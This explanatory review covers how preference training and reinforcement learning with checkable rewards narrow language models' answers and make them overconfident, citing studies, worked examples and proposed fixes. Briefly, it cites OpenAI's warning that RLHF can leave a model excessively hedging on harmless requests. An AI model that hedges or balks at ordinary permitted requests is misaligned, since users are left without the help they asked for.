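A weaker penalty pushes the preference-trained model towards a single answer. With the correctness reward, a weaker penalty removes the wrong answers, but A stays twice as likely as B at every β. Wu and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards in general, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

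The overall variety of a model's output can even rise. Wu and colleagues describe a model that gives one wrong response 90% of the time and one right response 10% of the time. A moderate reward brings the two to 50/50, which raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. More often, a model has many different wrong answers, and removing them reduces variety even though the right answers keep the same proportions relative to one another.

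GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless count equal rewards among the causes of collapse, because by their stricter standard every high-reward answer should end up with a high probability. If derivation A starts with a probability of 0.2 and B with one in a million, equal rewards do not correct that initial imbalance, and B remains negligible beside A whatever the value of β.

Their remedy, called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), raises the reward of rarer good answers just enough to cancel the starting imbalance. With β = 0.1, derivation B would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to become as likely as A. They also tested MARA with a learned reward model, training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real chats. On a set of creative questions, the model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The average was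 4.0 before training and 3.9 to 4.0 with two standard algorithms. One of the three diversity measures, based on the meaning of the responses, did not improve.

When β is exactly zero, the starting probabilities drop out of the objective, and any split between A and B earns the maximum average reward of 1, whether it is 67/33, 50/50 or 100/0. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained without a penalty. Maximising a preference reward without a penalty instead puts all the probability on a single answer, unless two or more tie exactly for the highest reward.

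### Rewards for matching one person's label

Some questions look checkable although people disagree about them, such as whether the post that split annotators 60/40 is hateful. Suppose that for each training example a program picks one annotator at random and gives the model a reward of 1 if its label matches that person's. If the model answers "hateful" with probability q, its average reward is

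0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average reward rises steadily with q, so without a KL penalty the optimum is to answer "hateful" every time, which earns 0.60 on average. A model that reproduced the 60/40 split would earn only 0.52. The minority's labels appear in the training data, but the reward averages over all the labels, so the optimum depends only on which label the majority chose. The reward also favours guessing over declining to answer, because a guess has some chance of being rewarded.

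With a KL penalty, the outcome again depends on β. The two labels have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. A model that starts at 60/40 moves to about 65/35 at β = 1, 92/8 at β = 0.1 and 99/1 at β = 0.05. If the answer key contains only the majority label, the gap rises to 1, and at β = 0.1 the minority label practically disappears.

RLVR therefore does not protect minority views on disputed questions. The two derivations kept their proportions because every checker accepted both. But the labels on a disputed question earn different average rewards, so the optimum resembles that of preference training.

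### A published proposition that goes too far

Ma and colleagues attribute the overconfidence that RLVR causes to the optimum of its training objective. Their Proposition 4.1 states that, without explicit entropy regularisation, any solution that maximises expected accuracy puts probability 1 on a single correct response.

Maximising expected accuracy does not require a model to put all its probability on one response. A model that uses derivation A two-thirds of the time and derivation B one-third is always right, so its expected accuracy is 1, the highest possible.

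The error is in a step about linear programming. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the response probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has all the probability. This proves that an optimum of the stated form exists, but there may be others, because if two corners are optimal, so is every mixture of them. The detailed proof in the paper's appendix includes the fact that any distribution over correct responses attains the same optimal value, but its conclusion covers only optima at corners. The proposition holds for every optimum only when exactly one response is correct. Korbak and colleagues had already stated the result accurately in 2022, writing that an unpenalised optimum puts probability only on the best sequences, of which there may be several.

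One part of the argument still holds. If all correct responses end in the same final answer, every optimum puts all its probability on that answer, however many derivations lead to it. That certainty is justified for a question the model has learned to solve. Ma and colleagues also argue that the model becomes certain on similar questions that it gets wrong. This is plausible, but it is a claim about generalisation, which the optimum for one question cannot prove. Their measurements of rising confidence don't depend on the proposition.

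### How training narrows a model anyway

If a correctness reward scores all right answers equally, something else must explain why RLVR-trained models often concentrate on a few of them. At the KL-penalised optimum, training would never lower a model's chance of giving at least one right answer in a given number of attempts. Wu and colleagues found that this chance fell for some questions. ProRL-1.5B-v2, an RLVR model trained from a distilled reasoning model, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved in up to thousands of attempts, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

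Repeated sampling explains much of this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the more likely a correct answer is, the more often the model samples it and the more often training reinforces it, which makes it more likely still.

The example with two derivations shows this cycle. Suppose training adjusts a separate raw score, or logit, for each answer by ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward. The expected change in an answer's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The average starts at 0.3, so A's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units and B's by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Both derivations become more likely, but A's lead grows. The path below follows these expected updates in very small steps, with no randomness.

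| Total probability of right answers | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2:1 |
| 67% | 50% | 17% | 3:1 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5:1 |
| 98% | 89% | 9% | 10:1 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 5% | 20:1 |

B's probability rises at first, as that of the wrong answers falls, and then drops as A's continues to rise. An update that multiplied the probabilities of A and B by the same factor would have reached the same accuracy and kept the ratio at 2:1, so the narrowing in this example comes from the update rule. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow. With or without that division, the shift towards A slows as wrong answers disappear, because right answers then have almost no advantage over the average. A language model is more complicated than this example with three adjustable scores, because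 changing the probability of one derivation also affects others that share its tokens or ideas.

When samples are small, chance also affects which derivations are reinforced. In a group of eight answers, derivation B, with a probability of 0.1, fails to appear 43% of the time, compared with 17% for A. When only A appears among the right answers, the update makes A more likely and does not directly reinforce B. Even two derivations that start out equally likely can end up with different probabilities this way.

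GX-Chen and colleagues observed such a collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both and a KL penalty whose strength varied between runs. With the standard objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every penalty strength, so unless that ratio was extreme, training narrowed the model's output more than the objective required. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

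Longer training can keep narrowing the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, even after its single-attempt accuracy has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight answers per problem. On two harder test sets, average accuracy on a single attempt (Pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20. Over the same period, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

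They explain the difference by which problems produce the updates. If one of eight answers to a problem is right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further updates on that problem can make the model more reliable but can barely improve Pass@256. During training, the share of problems with at least seven right answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so training increasingly used problems the model could already solve.

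An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this account. When they restricted updates to problems where all eight answers were wrong, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Updates on problems with higher success rates caused progressively larger declines. Standard GRPO makes no update when all the answers are wrong, but this experiment used rewards of +1 and −1, which allow a training method to make wrong answers less likely even when there is no right one to reinforce.

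The narrowing also spreads to questions that the model cannot solve. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They counted the distinct final answers given during training and compared them with the same number of samples from the starting model. The models in training gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the starting models did, and eventually solved fewer questions in total. An unsolved question produces no update of its own, so its answers should lose variety only through the influence of other questions. Song and colleagues conclude that the concentration of answers on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones. This matters for confidence because samples that agree on a wrong answer can make a model look sure of it.

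The model's limits may contribute, because a network might be unable to represent the ideal distribution, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β then leads to collapse, because as β shrinks, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose, in the example with two derivations, that training can reach only two models. One keeps A and B at 2:1 but is wrong 5% of the time. The other uses only A and is wrong 1% of the time. Their KL divergences from the starting model are 0.96 and 1.54. At β = 0.1 the varied model scores higher, 0.854 to 0.836, but at β = 0.05 the narrow one does, 0.913 to 0.902. The KL penalty therefore affects variety among right answers here, although it would not if training could reach the exact optimum.

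The penalty can instead use the "forward" KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers rather than the trained model's and penalises their loss more heavily. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected such alternatives as a remedy for RLVR's loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward version also leaves the proportions among right answers unchanged at the exact optimum, and Xiao and colleagues find that other divergences do not remove the bias in the preference case. These results concern the optimum, so a different penalty may still help if training does not reach it.

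Wu and colleagues found further evidence that the procedure matters when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset by SFT and by DAPO, an RLVR method. With 256 attempts per question, SFT maintained or increased the number of solved questions on all six benchmarks, whereas DAPO reduced it on four. DAPO still did better on several of them when the model had only a few attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-reinforcement, because SFT also supplies example solutions that the model did not write. SFT can also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the loss of variety in the OLMo 3 Think models came from SFT on reasoning text from just two teacher models.

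## Overconfidence after training on human preferences

Preference training can make a model overconfident in two ways. It can concentrate token probabilities on one answer, as one would expect at the optimum when the KL penalty is small. It can also make the model's wording more assertive, because raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Researchers noticed the change in token probabilities first.

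### Calibration before and after RLHF

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with lettered options and measured the probability it assigned to each letter. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

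The base models could also judge their own answers to some extent. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model an answer it had written and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, but fairly well calibrated with them. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA and used the share that were right as the training target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage.

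In a brief side experiment, the same team tested a model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were far too extreme, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. A temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2.5, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become roughly 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The ranking of the options does not change, so the model still picks the same answer.

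The optimum under a KL penalty helps explain why such a simple correction can work. In the earlier example, the model started at 60/40 and 60% of raters preferred the first answer. The optimum raised the starting odds to the power 1 + 1/β, so a temperature of 1 + 1/β would restore 60/40 exactly. The correction is exact here because the reward favoured the same answer as the starting model, and by a matching amount. If training changes which option is most likely, adjusting the temperature cannot change it back.

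The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and compared the probability GPT-4 assigned to each option (A to D) with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The two models were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exam questions, so a change in accuracy probably does not explain the difference.

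### Isolating preference training

The GPT-4 comparison, often cited as evidence about RLHF, is between a base model and a finished one, so it cannot separate the effect of preference training from the effects of other post-training stages. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the probabilities from the chat version of Llama-2-70B were generally worse calibrated than the base model's, but that version had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison has the same limitation.

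A better test also includes the model after SFT but before preference training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models trained from it, one with SFT and one with SFT followed by DPO. They measured confidence over the meanings of answers, so that two wordings of the same answer counted together. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration, at least in this model family.

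*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT and with DPO. In the DPO pairs for classification tasks, the chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is a randomly drawn wrong label, so human preferences, such as a liking for a confident tone, cannot affect the result. SFT produced well-calibrated token probabilities, while DPO made calibration worse. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of additional training.

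The DPO objective alone can produce this overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. The SFT loss, −log π(correct answer), is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. In the DPO data, "yes" beats "no" in 70% of the pairs, and the optimum exaggerates that majority just as it does a majority among raters. With β = 0.05, the value in the experiment, a model that began at 50/50 would end up more than 99.9999% sure of "yes" and would be wrong 30% of the time.

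*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to the same preference collapse that suppresses minority preferences. It argues that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses will do the same with the letters A to D. The high ECE of the three DPO models tested fits this account, but the paper did not test directly whether this carries over from long responses to single letters. The fourth model, Vicuna-7B, had an ECE of 0.14. The paper describes it as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it by SFT on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT, so its overconfidence cannot come from preference training of its own.

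The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

### Raters and hedged answers

Training also changes how answers are worded. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") in the output of three GPT-3 models. The base model and the SFT model hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama-2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, although that comparison again combines SFT with RLHF.

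To find the source of the overconfidence, Zhou and colleagues examined four sets of preference data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements about 9% more often than either emphatic or hedged ones. These raters therefore did not favour emphatic certainty, and they disliked hedging only mildly. Some of that dislike may have been justified, because the counts do not control for whether the hedged answers were worse.

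A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. For questions about capital cities, it gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the plain one is preferred. The test used opening words without an answer, so the scores may not apply to complete responses.

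In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on complete answers, including the model Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should prefer the plain version when X is right and the hedged version when X is wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top model on a leading benchmark for reward models, preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time, and scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time. Averaged over the five models and four question sets, hedging the right answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The older model from Zhou and colleagues' study had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but was the weakest at telling right answers from wrong ones.

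However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models chose vague answers and answers full of jargon much more often than people did. OpenAI also warned in its GPT-4 report that RLHF can leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests. The bias therefore seems to be against explicit admissions of doubt about an answer more than against caution in general.

Raters may overlook the value of hedges. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe a statement when its tone is assertive. But hedges can help people decide whether to trust an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of answers to difficult trivia questions. Participants chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers but relied on about 90% of both the emphatic and the plain ones, evidently treating plain statements as confident.

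Hedges only help if they fall on the statements that are likely to be wrong. In a collaborative task described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's incorrect turns. When the researchers added hedges to every incorrect turn and no others, acceptance of those turns fell to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When they instead placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance. There were too few turns to rule out a moderate effect.

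### Reward models prefer high confidence scores

Ordinary preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so it is unclear how such scores will affect a reward model's ratings. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. They added a prompt asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3.

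In two of the tests, the reward model compared identical answers with different confidence scores. In another, the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one. The table gives the published counts as percentages. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained with DPO. It can act as a reward model because the change in an answer's probability during training serves as the answer's reward score. The last row shows the effect of a correction to the Llama 3 reward model.

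| Reward model | Picks the better answer, no scores attached | Prefers high confidence on the better answer | Prefers high confidence on the worse answer | Picks the better answer when it has the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 41% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 48% |
| The same model after correction | 82% | 64% | 38% | 69% |

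ArmoRM usually preferred the better answer, but it chose the worse one in most pairs when that answer included a single line expressing high confidence. The DPO model had a much weaker bias. The worse answers in RewardBench are not always factually wrong, so these results concern answer quality in general.

Leng and colleagues also compared preference-trained models with the SFT models they came from, which isolates the effect of preference training better than a comparison with a base model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, a PPO model and a DPO model both gave mostly high confidence scores, while the scores from their SFT predecessors were spread over more of the scale.

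In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested each on six question sets, once with direct answers and once with a chain of thought. They write that standard PPO worsened calibration compared with SFT, but their results are mixed. ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of the 12 tests with Llama 3 and in 4 of the 12 with Mistral.

Higher accuracy explains much of this. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which implies that average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. This sum rises in all 24 tests, by about one percentage point on average. PPO therefore probably raised the models' stated confidence, but they were already severely overconfident after SFT.

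The uncorrected reward model's bias had a much larger effect in a variant where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. After this training, Llama 3's implied average confidence when answering directly rose to between 99% and 100% on all six question sets, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. The effect on Mistral was weaker.

### Two corrections during training

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M corrects the reward model before the reinforcement learning begins. Each training pair becomes four texts, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Additional training then minimises

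−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The corrected model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence line, scores the answer by itself, and compares that score r with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

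r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 with 90% confidence gets a reward of 1.9, and one that scores 0.5 with the same confidence gets 0.1. With 10% confidence, the weaker answer would get 0.9.

The table shows ECE for Llama 3 on three of the question sets, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training | CommonsenseQA, direct answer | GSM8K, chain of thought | TruthfulQA, direct answer |
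|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 (72%) | 0.437 (55%) | 0.461 (41%) |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 (76%) | 0.257 (74%) | 0.425 (47%) |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward | 0.222 (77%) | 0.255 (74%) | 0.548 (44%) |
| PPO-M | 0.121 (77%) | 0.191 (77%) | 0.399 (47%) |
| PPO-C | 0.046 (77%) | 0.155 (76%) | 0.349 (45%) |

Across both models, PPO-M had a lower ECE than standard PPO in 23 of 24 tests, and PPO-C did in all 24. Their scores on two chat benchmarks stayed close to those of standard PPO. However, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved in only 13 tests with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C. Much of the gain in ECE therefore came from the models stating lower confidence overall.

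Another limitation of the PPO-C formula is that its adjustment is linear in s. A model therefore maximises its reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below, and honestly stating 70% is never the best choice. The formula also compares the reward model's score for a response with an average score, which doesn't measure whether the response is correct.

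Leng and colleagues extended PPO-M's loss to DPO. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, this cut the ECE of a Mistral DPO model from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered it to 0.116, so only part of the improvement came from the new loss.

### When stated confidence is the better measure

Tian and colleagues appear to contradict these results. They tested five models that they describe as RLHF models on factual questions, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from agreement among ten samples. They asked for stated confidence in several ways, including a single guess with a probability and four guesses, each with a probability. The table gives ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

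| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, stated confidence was better for only three of the five models on this set, and only slightly. Most of the improvement came from asking for several guesses, which makes the model produce alternatives before it gives a probability. Even with several guesses, GPT-4's ECE was 0.20 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

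The two findings are compatible because Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after preference training, while Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in finished models. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time throughout. Before preference training, its samples agree 70% of the time and its stated confidence is 80%. Afterwards, its samples agree 95% of the time and its stated confidence is 88%. Training has raised stated confidence, as Leng and colleagues found, but stated confidence is now closer to the model's accuracy (28 points too high) than agreement is (35 points too high).

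Stated confidence is not always better calibrated than token probabilities. In the instruction-tuned models tested on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence was far above token probabilities. The advantage Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence may therefore depend on the models, the prompts and the kind of question, and they left open whether it extends to reasoning tasks.

### Repairing a finished model

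Developers who have only the finished model can still correct its probabilities. Temperature scaling does so with a single number, chosen on questions with known answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared it with what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is SFT on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested both methods on 2,000 further questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from outside the training data. The table gives ECE for the three models trained with DPO, first on similar questions and then on ARC-Challenge.

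| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

CFT also raised accuracy by two to four points on questions like those in training, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues found little change in chat quality. Its advantage over temperature scaling, though, is in calibration measured only on the option the model gives the highest probability. When the team measured calibration across all four options, temperature scaling did better than CFT for every model on questions like those in training. CFT also covers only single-letter answers, so it may not improve the calibration of the confidence a chat model expresses in a paragraph.

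More recent methods are meant to improve calibration without reducing ability. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration settings together, using one objective to discourage overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

Fein and colleagues instead intervene in the reward model. They average its internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, take the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtract the activations' component along that direction before the model computes a score. Before the correction, hedging a right answer lowered average accuracy by between 9 and 31 points across five models. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in all five. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench,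 stayed at 70.1%. A related correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was more fragile. In one model, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, then fell to almost zero at 1.5 times that strength. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards. Leng and colleagues' results with PPO-M suggest that such a correction can carry over to the trained model, but they showed this only for numerical confidence in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

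Effective fixes have therefore existed since at least 2025, but it is unclear how widely developers use them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) still argued that standard training degrades calibration, because developers optimise what they measure and generally do not measure calibration. Its evidence on RLHF is the GPT-4 report from 2023. Current models have usually been trained with RLVR as well, so their overconfidence may have another source.

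## Overconfidence after training on checkable answers

A correctness reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so RLVR doesn't directly push that confidence up or down. Researchers have still reported large effects, which seem to conflict. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR on factual questions, and it then stated near-certainty about almost everything. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models, many of them trained with RLVR, were better calibrated than instruction-tuned models in almost every comparison. The two studies used different starting models, different ways of asking for confidence and very different amounts of reasoning.

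### Near-certainty after plain RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model therefore often had to answer from memory or guess, and any exact match with the answer key earned the reward.

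They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. They also repeated the experiment with different training questions and starting models. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence.

| Starting model and training task | Trained task, before | Trained task, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
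|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, HotpotQA | 16.4%, 0.79 | 61.7%, 0.38 | 47.8%, 0.48 | 50.8%, 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1%, 0.34 | 62.7%, 0.36 | 62.8%, 0.28 | 65.5%, 0.29 |

In the first row, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but this doesn't show that the model became better calibrated. The new ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of questions the model got wrong, 0.37, and AUROC was 0.50. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer produces exactly this pattern, because only wrong answers add to its error and each adds the maximum. ECE also matches the share of wrong answers on individual test sets. The model got 12.4% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions right, with an ECE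 of 0.88, and 90.8% of CommonsenseQA's questions right, with an ECE of 0.09. It was just as certain on both, so ECE was lower on CommonsenseQA because the questions were easier.

The base model was already very confident. Adding its accuracy and ECE gives an implied average confidence of about 93%, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. RLVR raised this to almost 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so ECE fell. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so ECE rose almost as much as confidence did, from 0.40 to 0.46.

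Training on mathematics raised ECE on other tasks from 0.45 to 0.49, even though accuracy on them improved by almost five points. ECE on other tasks barely changed for OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Their accuracy rose by about three points, which implies that their average confidence rose by three or four points.

One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The base model answered Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence.

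Part of the increase may come from how the team asked for confidence. They prompted the base model to include a confidence score in its response. The RLVR model had learned to write only its reasoning and an answer, so they appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence and let the model fill in a number from 0 to 100. When they instead prompted it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, ECE fell to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the other tasks. The second figure is about the same as the base model's original score, so the new prompt removed most of the calibration error that RLVR appeared to have added outside the training task. However, the team did not report the base model's results with the same prompt, and it might have improved too.

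### Rising confidence during training

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, using the mode that answers without extended reasoning. The model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Confidence also varied less between answers, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

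The paper's text reports that positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the 2024 AIME, but its results table lists the same two numbers, to within rounding, as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. For the 2024 AIME alone, the table gives 0.431 before training and 0.505 after. Under the published formula, PCE adds up only some of the terms that make up ECE, so with the same bins it cannot exceed ECE. Yet after training, the average PCE is 0.362 and the average ECE is 0.248. The PCE values must therefore have been calculated differently, perhaps by dividing by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers. This makes a rise in PCE weaker evidence here than it would be if the values followed the published formula.

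The other measures give a more reliable picture. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

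Accuracy rose by 11 points, but ECE fell by only about 0.06 on either measure. By the same calculation as before, average confidence rose by about five points. AUROC also fell, and stated confidence was then barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on coding problems, however, AUROC rose on all three coding benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. RLVR can thus raise a model's confidence without making it worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

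### Why answer tokens are almost always certain

Damani and colleagues had attributed inflated token probabilities to answers already being settled in the reasoning. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, CommonsenseQA and the moderation of harmful prompts. Every answer was a single token, such as "B" or "unsafe", and they used its probability as the model's confidence.

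Before any further training, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question. In every combination of model and task, at least 94% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong.

When a model had labelled a prompt "safe", they then replaced its reasoning with reasoning about a different prompt that had ended in "unsafe". The model changed its answer to match the inserted text in 92% to 100% of cases. The new answer again had a probability close to 1, although the mismatch between prompt and reasoning should have made the model less sure. The probability of the answer token therefore measures how clearly the preceding text points to an answer, and contains little information about whether that answer is right.

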